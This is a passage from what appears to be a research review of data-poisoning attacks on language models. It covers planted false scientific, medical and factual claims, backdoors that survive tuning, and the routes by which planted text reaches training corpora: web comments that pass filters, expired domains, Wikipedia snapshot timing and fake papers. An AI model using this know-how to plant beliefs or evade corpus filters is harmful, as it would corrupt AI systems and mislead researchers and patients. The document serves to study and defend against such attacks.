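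Hu and colleagues found that tuning made their backdoor more effective. In their largest model, its average success rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% once the model had learned the format of a conversation. The most effective planted documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, while imitations of the desired conversation were much less effective after tuning. The researchers suggest that clean tuning teaches a model how to respond without correcting what it has learned about the world. If the same holds for scientific claims, a planted belief could survive tuning better than a planted way of answering. However, their experiment involved a fixed command, not a judgment between two hypotheses.

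In the experiment with 10,000 passages, the shift was about five times as large in the base model as in the tuned model, which made it much easier to distinguish from chance. A research group that relies on a tuned model would therefore benefit from testing the base model too, if it has access to one.

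## Training experiments with false scientific and medical claims

Several research groups have trained language models on false factual claims, and some then checked whether the models used those claims in later answers and decisions. Most trained an existing model further instead of repeating its pretraining, which would cost much more. The false text therefore made up a far larger share of the training text than an outsider could expect to contribute.

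### How answers follow the balance of true and false text

In *Layer of Truth*, Svetlana Churina, Niranjan Chebrolu and Kokil Jaidka paired 52 well-established facts with plausible false versions. For example, they paired gold's correct atomic number, 79, with 78. They restated both versions in the style of news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and academic papers, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts.

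The poison ratio in this experiment is the share of statements about these facts that were false. At a ratio of 10%, a model saw about nine statements of the true answer for each statement of the false one. The training text contained only statements about these facts, but in a pretraining corpus the same ratio could come from a tiny share of the text. If a corpus of a trillion tokens contained 900,000 tokens supporting the accepted view of some question, 100,000 planted tokens against it would give a poison ratio of 10% while making up only 0.00001% of the corpus.

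The share of false answers rose from 5–9% at a ratio of 10% to 27–33% at 50%, and to more than 55% at ratios of 90% or higher. It peaked at about 64% in the largest model. Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither version.

Excluding those unclear answers, the split between correct and false answers roughly matched the split in the training text, as the frequency formula predicts. At a ratio of 10%, the model with 3 billion parameters gave 64% correct and 8% false answers, so 11% of its clear answers were false. At 50%, we can infer from the figures that between 36% and 51% of clear answers were false.

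The models' preferred answers stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped quickly, so an audit shortly before a flip would have found little sign of it. When all the text was false, the change became visible after about 1,000 steps, or at most a million tokens.

Most studies of this kind report which answer a model prefers but not by how much. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives the underlying odds for one case. The training text contained 465 true statements about the capital of each of 11 countries, and Tian and Rizoiu added 500 or 1,000 false ones, such as "the capital of France is Berlin." They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that received extra true statements instead.

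After training with 500 false statements per country, a model with half a billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. A pass-or-fail test would show no effect in those cases, but the model's margin in favour of the true capital had fallen from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. For a capital whose name is one token long, odds of about 98 million to 1 in favour of the truth fell to about 1.2 to 1. In the other 18 cases, the model preferred the false capital by 0.30 nats per token.

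On average over all 33 cases, the false capital leads by about 0.1 nats per token. The frequency formula predicts ln(500/465), or about 0.07. The close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the balance of statements in the new training text had almost completely replaced what the model had learned earlier.

With 1,000 false statements, the same model preferred the false capital on every direct question. If the formula still holds for that many statements, the model favored the false capital over the true one by odds of only about 2 to 1.

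A shift of 18 nats would be a very large change in a prior. Offsetting it would take about 365 more coating tests at 0.05 nats per test. However, the false statements made up about 21% of the tokens in this training run, and the model was very small.

### Vaccine misinformation at 0.001% of the corpus

Daniel Alber and colleagues tested a much lower rate in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, according to NYU Langone, where team leader Eric Oermann works. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8% when the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 generated articles that cost five dollars to produce.

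Graf and colleagues also tested poison rates this low, but Alber's team had clinicians judge passages that the models wrote instead of comparing the probabilities of rival statements. The clinicians did not know which model had written each passage. A rise in harmful passages shows that planted medical text can affect what a model writes, but not how much it changes the odds between "this vaccine is safe" and its denial.

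TechSpot reports that even at this rate, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for a clean model. It also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover. If misinformation spreads to related subjects during training, an attacker would have less control over the effects of real tampering than in the coating example.

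The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate keeps the planted share of the corpus constant, so it is too high if the number of planted documents matters more than their share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

### Which claims take hold, and how deeply

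In an April 2025 post on Anthropic's research blog, Rowan Wang and colleagues described synthetic document finetuning, a way to change what a model treats as true. The method trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all take a chosen claim for granted. They and others have studied it as a tool for developers, who might want to control a model's beliefs for safety reasons. It also shows what coordinated planted text can do under favourable conditions.

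Slocum and colleagues used the method to test how deeply a model holds such beliefs. They chose 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some described events after the model's training data ended, and others described plausible recent events that did not happen. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. For each claim, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

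They then tested whether the false claim affected tasks that did not mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models consistently acted on the claims they had learned, except for the most implausible ones. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

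Most of the beliefs also survived challenges. The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, but this reduced agreement with the claims only slightly. In four-turn debates, a second model pointed out contradictions, and the trained models often defended the claims with details from the documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. One reasoning model noted that bakers commonly recommend baking at 350°F but still concluded that 450°F was best.

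Models learned the most implausible claims less robustly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer, relative to the true one, accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of Slocum and colleagues' tests. The model's plausibility rating for a claim was a weaker predictor.

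A model's prior for a claim thus strongly affects how easily further training can raise that prior. Open scientific questions are good targets for poisoning in this respect, because experts find all the rival answers plausible.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the same documents to cite well-known institutions, invented institutions or no one, and the models learned the claim about equally well from each version. They learned it somewhat less well when everyday language replaced technical language. The models did not weigh each claim by who had made it, which contextualization would require a Scientist AI to do.

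With the number of documents fixed, a narrow set worked about as well as a varied one on direct questions, but the varied set worked much better on tasks that used the claim indirectly.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Standard probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Probes trained to find implanted falsehoods could identify the technical errors and the implausible claims, but missed all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it. An auditor would need a collection of known implanted claims to train such a probe, and the probe would work worst on the most plausible claims.

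The figures for the models' behaviour, like the preference scores for products, are based on counts of answers and do not measure a prior. A judge model decided whether each answer agreed more with the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous cases.

### From a stated fact to a decision

A model that has learned a false fact may not follow it consistently in later decisions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a program has to find a country's capital among eight cities. These are the true capital, the false one from the training text and six others. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions from the program, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and the program picks the city that best matches the answers. Because the program is fixed, only the model's answers can change the program's choice.

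After training with 1,000 false statements per country, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters preferred the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct questions. In the game, they led the program to the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time, which was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than matched models given true statements.

The questions are partly redundant, so the program can correct a single wrong answer, but this does not explain the whole gap. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with about 27–29% for clean models. The false fact already had much less effect when the question changed from "what is the capital?" to "is it one of these?"

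False training also increased other errors. Gemma-2-9B found the correct capital on 88.1% of boards after truthful training and 61.7% after false training, a drop of 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Some answers fit the true capital and others the false one, and together they can point to a third city that nobody promoted.

A system like Ellis's, which scores hypotheses directly, would be exposed to the full effect seen on direct questions. A system that asks the model indirect questions might be influenced less by the planted claim but make more errors that look unrelated to it. Those errors would be hard to trace to an attacker.

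The smallest model also switched to false capitals in cases where it still answered direct questions about the fact correctly. With 500 false statements per country, its choice moved from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those involved facts it still answered correctly. Two clean models trained with different random seeds differed in this way on only about three boards for comparable facts.

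Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the models by training them on the true facts. In one experiment, where poisoning had replaced the true statements with false ones, the repaired models ranked the true capital higher in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but found it on only 10.8% of boards in the game, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models given the same extra training found it on 88.4%.

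An outside attacker cannot delete true statements, so a second experiment, which added false statements beside the true ones, is more relevant. The damage was much smaller. Accuracy in the game after the repair was 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before, and the repaired models were not consistently worse than clean ones with the same extra training. Both experiments used one family of models and three runs.

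Besides simple facts such as capitals, the same study examined a disputed cause, that of Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed during the fires that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts thus used an inflated number to support the hypothesis that arsonists caused the fires.

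The researchers trained a model on 100 short passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of its training text. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model claimed that police had made arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 repeated the planted figure of 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed eight of the 15.

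A follow-up varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages referred to arrests for arson, the false claim appeared in 58% of answers even if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% if they gave 183. When the passages referred to charges, the false claim never appeared with either number. Each figure is based on only 12 answers and one set of claims. Still, the result suggests that an attacker could promote a hypothesis with documents whose numbers are all accurate, which would be harder to catch by checking figures.

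Evidence corrected the bushfire models more easily than argument corrected the models of Slocum and colleagues. When the prompt explained the correct legal categories, none of 12 answers included a claim that there had been arson arrests. The two studies used different models and amounts of training, and neither compared evidence with argument directly. The difference in resistance matters for systems such as AutoDiscovery because a planted belief that resists contrary results can distort the model's answers both before and after an experiment.

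### What standard benchmarks miss

Developers usually compare models on standard benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers. These tests often missed the changes described here. In the vaccine experiment, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on common benchmarks. Changes made directly to a finished model can be just as hard to notice. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, without reducing its performance on other tasks. That attack requires access to the weights, which someone who only publishes text does not have.

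When a benchmark score falls after training on false claims, the false content may not be the cause. In tests by Tian and Rizoiu, most of the loss came from the narrow extra training, whether or not its content was true. They tested a model with 9 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions on many academic subjects. Training on false capitals lowered its score by 4.39 points, and a matched model trained on true capitals lost only 0.31 points less. Training on a false claim about the spleen lowered the score by 8.0 points, compared with 7.8 for truthful training.

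The same caution applies to *Layer of Truth*, which attributes a decline in its models' scores to false content, although a control model trained only on true text declined about as much. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% before training and averaged 37–41% after training on poisoned text, depending on the poison ratio. The control lost 15 to 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 21 to 27 points and had no such control.

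Scores on two other tests in that study hardly changed. Average scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, stayed within about 1.3 points of their starting values, even when more than half of the answers on the 52 facts were false. Scores on a test of whether models give helpful and harmless answers changed by less than one point. On a logic test, the larger model rose from 47% to between 73% and 81%, while the smaller one fell from 86% to about 80%. It is odd that the larger model started so far behind the smaller one, so its gain may have more to do with the format of its answers than with better reasoning.

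These flat scores resemble the theoretical result that a tampered prior leaves the likelihoods unchanged. That result holds exactly for fully specified hypotheses, whereas a benchmark score stays flat only because few of its questions depend on the planted claim. Adding enough questions about that claim would change the score. A benchmark score is therefore closer to the third sense of fit, the accuracy of predictions.

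Benchmarks also have limited precision. In the experiment with false capitals, the 95% interval for the difference between false and truthful training ran from 0.86 points lower to 0.24 points higher. On 14,042 questions, that range runs from about 120 fewer correct answers to 33 more, so a false belief that affected a few dozen questions could easily go unnoticed.

An unchanged score also does not show that the likelihoods are intact in systems where the language model itself interprets the experimental results. A better test would be to ask the model about the rival hypotheses directly, in several wordings, and record its probabilities as well as its preferred answers. But testers would have to know which hypotheses to ask about, which is difficult because attackers don't disclose their targets.

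### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also tested a screen that compares medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content. About a fifth of the passages it flagged were false alarms. The screen does not need access to the model's weights or training data, and NYU Langone notes that it can run on consumer hardware.

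Screening against the graph would help most with claims that contradict established medicine. It is less suited to a learned prior over open hypotheses. Planted text could raise the probability a model assigns to a hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.5 without the model writing anything false. A new hypothesis and its rivals will also be missing from the graph, so the screen will have nothing to compare them against.

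The graph can also be a target, because developers often build such graphs automatically from published papers. In 2024, Yang and colleagues showed this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Scorpius, a system that generates a fake paper abstract linking a chosen drug to a chosen disease. They used a graph built from 3,818,528 papers and a program that uses the graph to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. Adding one fake abstract moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

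One abstract is about 0.00003% of that collection. The software that builds the graph can turn one sentence into a new link, so no language model had to learn from the abstract through repeated training. If few papers mention a drug and a disease together, that link may have little competition. The fake abstracts scored better than text from ChatGPT on perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is. The researchers suggest that people would therefore struggle to spot them, though an expert may still find predictable text unconvincing.

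This experiment comes closer than the others to the way scientists choose hypotheses. A laboratory that can test only ten drugs will test those at the top of the list, and one fake abstract could change which drugs are there. However, a drug's rank doesn't measure its prior probability. Moving a drug from 900th place to eighth could reflect a large or very small change in that probability, depending on how close together the candidates' probabilities are.

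### The missing step from prior to posterior

No published study has traced a planted claim through a model's prior to a posterior over scientific hypotheses. The game with eight cities has part of the structure such a study needs, because a fixed rule combines the model's answers into a choice. But all the information in the game comes from the model, whereas a posterior also depends on outside data. Scorpius changed a ranking of hypotheses, but the experiment stopped before anyone tested the drugs.

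Some systems score each hypothesis with a language model and calculate the likelihood separately. Bayes' rule then determines how a change in the prior odds affects the posterior odds, so the missing experiment would mainly involve training a clean and a poisoned model and measuring how far their prior odds differ on the hypotheses in question. The effect of planted text on a system's conclusions is much harder to predict when the language model also proposes the hypotheses, writes the statistical programs or interprets the results, and no one has measured it in such systems.

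## How planted text enters training corpora, and cases seen so far

In the training experiments, researchers put the false documents into the corpus themselves. An outsider has to publish the text, wait for a crawler to collect it, and hope the developer's filters keep it. Researchers can estimate how likely this is to succeed without attacking a real corpus, and several incidents since 2024 give some idea of what happens to false text on the open web.

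### The chance that a planted comment reaches a corpus

Besides training models on planted product comparisons, Graf and colleagues estimated how often such passages would reach a corpus if an attacker posted them as comments on other people's web pages. They worked with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that makes up 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the open corpus used in their experiments. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

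P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They also replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted ones, then ran the software that developers use to strip out menus and code. The planted comment survived 71.9% of the time.

The extracted text then went through Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and blocked sites kept 28.8% of the pages. English-language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores the quality of the writing kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. The overall probability is therefore

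0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number used to install the gibberish backdoor.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker would need to actually post about 6,300 comments to get 250 documents into the corpus. But many sites require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without one. An attacker who posted only where no account was needed would have to visit about 820,000 pages to post 6,300 comments, assuming that those pages survive filtering as well as the others.

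A belief shift would probably take much more. The roughly 10,000 planted passages behind the 11-point shift correspond to about 250,000 posted comments, the scale of a large spam campaign. If the effect depends on the poison rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need 2 million passages. That corresponds to about 50 million comments, which would be hard to hide.

The filters provide little protection against false claims because they score the whole page, so a comment benefits from the article above it. Pages with planted comments survived filtering almost as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%). In one test, a page scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic despite a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds to get them past the filters. This did not significantly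 improve survival, perhaps because the filters rarely rejected a page over its comment.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. The random characters of a gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2%, and the trigger phrase of another backdoor in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the text that backdoors depend on, but it often preserves a false claim about a hypothesis because the claim is written in ordinary sentences.

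Advertisements were not a workable way for an attacker to plant text. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text adverts, because most slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the adverts appeared inside sealed frames that text extraction cannot read, and the little advertising text outside those frames did not come from advertisers.

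Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own local copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, to avoid harming real sites. Spam protection on live sites would block some posts, so their estimate of 0.13% may be too high. The estimate also starts from pages known to be in a crawl, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages the next crawl will collect. It applies to one set of filters, and companies with secret filters may reject more or less. An attacker would need fewer comments to reach a given share of the corpus in a language with little text online.

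### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how someone might alter the data, and found two weaknesses in how developers collected it at the time.

Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Some of the domains on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users received. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, though not the captions.

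The second weakness was in Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which many developers use as training data. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a false edit just before it reached an article. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the saved copy would still contain the edit.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper. They warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six added integrity checks, which detect whether a downloaded file differs from the one originally listed. These checks don't detect text that was already false when the crawler first collected it, as with planted comments.

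Corpora have also changed, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, about half the share that Graf and colleagues estimate comments could reach. But Wikipedia may matter more for a scientific hypothesis than this comparison suggests, because an obscure subject may have one encyclopedia article and hardly any other general account.

### How many documents support a disputed claim

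The number of planted documents needed to change a prior may depend on how much genuine text supports each side. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured how much text supported each side of 12 disputed medical claims in three open corpora. They searched for pages that mentioned both key terms in a claim, such as "chelation" and "cancer", and had GPT-4o judge whether each page in a sample supported the claim or argued against it.

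The table gives their estimates for five claims in an earlier version of Dolma, which has 2.3 trillion tokens. The last column uses the frequency formula, which requires eight planted documents for each existing supporting document.

| Claim | Supporting documents | Share of documents taking a side that support it | Planted documents for a ninefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% | 368,000 |
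| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 40,000 |
| Chelation therapy treats cancer | 780 | 20% | 6,200 |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 330 | 66% | 2,600 |
| MMS, a bleach sold as a remedy, treats autism | 120 | 6% | 960 |

The formula is untested on claims like these, and the counts come from samples of at most 100 documents per claim. Even so, the first and last rows differ nearly 400-fold. These claims are also widely discussed, so a hypothesis about how one type of coating ages would probably have less text about it than any of them.

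Jia and colleagues then asked models about the claims. For two models whose corpora they could search, the share of documents that supported a claim predicted misleading answers better than the number of such documents did. The claims about fluoride and magnets had the highest shares, and none of the three models trained on open corpora denied either one. This fits the idea that planted text about a known hypothesis competes with existing text, although 12 claims are too few to be sure.

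The wording of the question mattered too. The general models supported a claim in 10% of their answers when the researchers asked whether there was any evidence for it, and in 31% when they asked how the supposed effect worked. A research system that asks a model to explain how a hypothesized effect works may therefore get more support for the hypothesis than one that asks whether it is true.

### Does one paper count for more?

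In a specialist field, the relevant training text may consist largely of research papers. Jia and colleagues also studied the abbreviations doctors use in clinical notes. Research papers supplied between a third and a half of the relevant documents in Dolma for a typical abbreviation, and 96% for "DLP" (dyslipidemia). One paper promoting a false hypothesis would be a noticeable part of the text in such a field.

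But a model may learn nothing from so little text. The abbreviation "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appears more than 10,000 times in a collection of hospital notes, but in only 12 relevant documents in Dolma and none in the other two corpora. Only one of the models tested defined it correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training text is not public. Similarly, in the backdoor experiments, 100 planted documents had no effect, but 250 did.

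A single false paper is therefore unlikely to change a prior that comes from pretraining alone. It could matter much more in a system that uses facts extracted from individual papers, like the knowledge graph attacked with Scorpius, or one that searches the literature while it works. The false claim could also spread if other researchers cite the paper, summarise it or copy it into reviews, which would add supporting documents without further effort from the attacker.

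The documents supporting the disputed medical claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research. But these were popular health claims. Support for a technical hypothesis that bloggers don't write about would have to come from papers, real or fake.

### Papers by people who do not exist

Producing fake papers in bulk is easy. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found 1,655 records on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, that claimed to come from two journals that do not exist. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps showed that 99% were registered in March and April 2026. Each had a genuine DOI, the permanent identifier that libraries and databases use to find papers.

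The researchers found these records through the names of invented authors. They had asked nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini to make up experts, and found that each family of models produces certain names more often than others. When asked for a pair of scientists, one version of Claude gave both "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" in 23% of its answers. Searches for such names led to the two journals. Brzozowski and Chung then retrieved everything on Zenodo under those journals' titles, without searching for any author. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in the results, with 77 papers.

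At the peak, someone was uploading about 25 records a day, a rate at which 250 documents would take ten days. The records cover many subjects and do not seem to promote any particular hypothesis, so the likely motive is to produce publications rather than to mislead a model. But they show that an attacker promoting a hypothesis could give 250 planted documents authors, journals, dates and DOIs that look real in a database.

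It is less clear whether a training corpus would include them. As of May 2026, none of the 1,655 had been indexed by Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that is one of the sources of research papers in Dolma. It had indexed two other papers under the name Elara Voss, which GPT models often use, so it does not reliably exclude invented authors. On ResearchGate, where academics share papers, the number of pages combining surnames from the list of invented authors rose to 62 in April 2026, while the number for comparable ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month.

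One finding of this project does concern training. It began when Brzozowski and colleagues were testing a method for recovering what a model had learned during fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities it gave to words before and after. The name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in models trained on five unrelated subjects. An earlier version of Claude had written the training documents for all of them and had filled them with a name it often used at the time, so the models picked up a detail that nobody had meant to teach them. The researchers could trace the name to its source because they knew what the models had trained on, which researchers seldom know about commercial models.

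Other kinds of contamination reach the literature through real authors. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, in which the same researchers flagged thousands of references to papers that seem not to exist. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A false reference makes a claim appear to have another source, and a system that treats claims as evidence, as Scientist AI would, could count that source as independent support.

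Some of this material comes from paper mills and similar operations. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* describes a network of plagiarised preprints (papers posted before peer review) under invented names. One preprint cited many unrelated papers by a real researcher, who asked the preprint server SSRN to remove it. Computing's *AI-enabled fakery has 'infiltrated academic publishing' say researchers* reports that dozens of papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Orrall's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a fake case report whose author confessed after a journal had published and retracted it.

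Retracting a paper protects a training corpus only if someone checks for retractions, because a copy crawled before the retraction still contains the original text and has no retraction notice. No one has measured whether any of these cases changed a model's view of a scientific question.

### Learned in training or found by search

False text can influence a chatbot in two ways, and reports of real incidents often confuse them. The model may have trained on the text, or the chatbot may have found it in a web search while preparing its answer. Text found by search enters the prompt but does not change the model.

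A search can find a planted page soon after its publication and will stop finding it after its removal. Training takes months, but its effect on the model persists even if every copy of the page disappears. Pretraining attacks have needed hundreds or thousands of documents, whereas an attack through search may need only one page if nothing else matches the query.

Only the first route changes a learned prior in the sense used here. AutoDiscovery takes its prior from the model's fixed parameters, so a page published after training cannot affect it. A research system that searched the literature before stating its prior would be exposed to both routes, and an attacker would not need to wait for a new model.

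The simplest way to tell whether a model learned planted text in training or found it through a web search is to repeat the question with search turned off. Dates can also help, because a model cannot have learned from text published after its training data ended. A link to a current page suggests a search, although models sometimes invent links.

### Bixonimania, an invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to teach students where language models get their information. The disease supposedly resulted from blue light from screens and caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in the spring of 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

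The team made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and he worked at a university that does not exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers stated that it was made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it.

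In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström begins her explanation with Common Crawl and its use in training. She also mentions that chatbots are connected to the internet, but does not describe a test that distinguished between these two routes. Training is an unlikely explanation for the first answers because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, which left a developer at most six weeks to collect the text, filter it, train a model and release it. The chatbots very probably found the posts by searching. Later models could have learned about the disease in training, because the text stayed online for two years.

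The chatbots' answers to questions that did not name the disease are more relevant to priors. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. The planted hypothesis ranked near the bottom of the possible diagnoses, roughly as one would expect if a handful of documents were set against an enormous literature on common eye problems.

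The name itself had no competing text because nobody had used the word before. In that way it resembled a backdoor's trigger more than a known hypothesis. It is easier to make a chatbot repeat a false definition of an unknown word than to change its answer to a disputed question.

The hoax also entered the research literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) cited one of the preprints in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now referred to it. That is plausible, but her account includes no measurement of the effect.

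The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the study in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the second hoax paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment. By then, the paper had been online for 23 months under a licence that allows anyone to copy it. Several chatbots began to give correct answers soon after the *Nature* article, which again suggests that the change came from search more than training. Searches for bixonimania now mostly return pages about the hoax, which could hide whatever a model learned from the original text.

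### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign to influence chatbots involves political claims, not scientific ones. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, which fits the low readership. Some researchers call this tactic of targeting chatbots "LLM grooming".

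In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes this in its headline as an attack on training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that they found the claims through search.

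Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less influence. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports their test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, run from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to it, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The UTS article also describes an informal test of two of NewsGuard's stories, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers.

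The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network was known to have spread, so its results reflect how chatbots respond when a user has already encountered the false claim. The two studies also tested different sets of chatbots, months apart. Both were small, and Alyukov and colleagues call theirs a small-scale analysis.

They attribute the references they found to data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, describes data voids as subjects on which a search returns few results from legitimate sources. If a propaganda site is one of the few that discuss a claim, a chatbot may cite that site even if nobody designed it to mislead chatbots. Lawfare likewise distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that reach search results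 because they have spread so widely.

The data-void explanation does not rule out an effect through training, because under the frequency formula planted text would also change a trained model most on subjects with little other text. The links are better evidence of search, because they show which pages the chatbot drew on when it answered. Neither study, as reported, compared the same models with search on and off, so the Pravda network's influence on the models themselves is still unknown.

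Data voids are common in science. A new hypothesis may have three papers and no critics because nobody has had time to test it. A search would then return mostly text by its supporters, whether or not they were honest. In Jia and colleagues' study of medical claims, the best predictor of a misleading answer was the share of documents on the false side, which suggests that the same imbalance can affect a trained model.

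### What a field case would have to measure

These incidents show that crawlers could reach false text and that chatbots sometimes repeated it. Showing that the text changed a model's prior would require comparing the model's odds for two rival hypotheses before and after it trained on the text, with search turned off. No published account of these cases includes this comparison.

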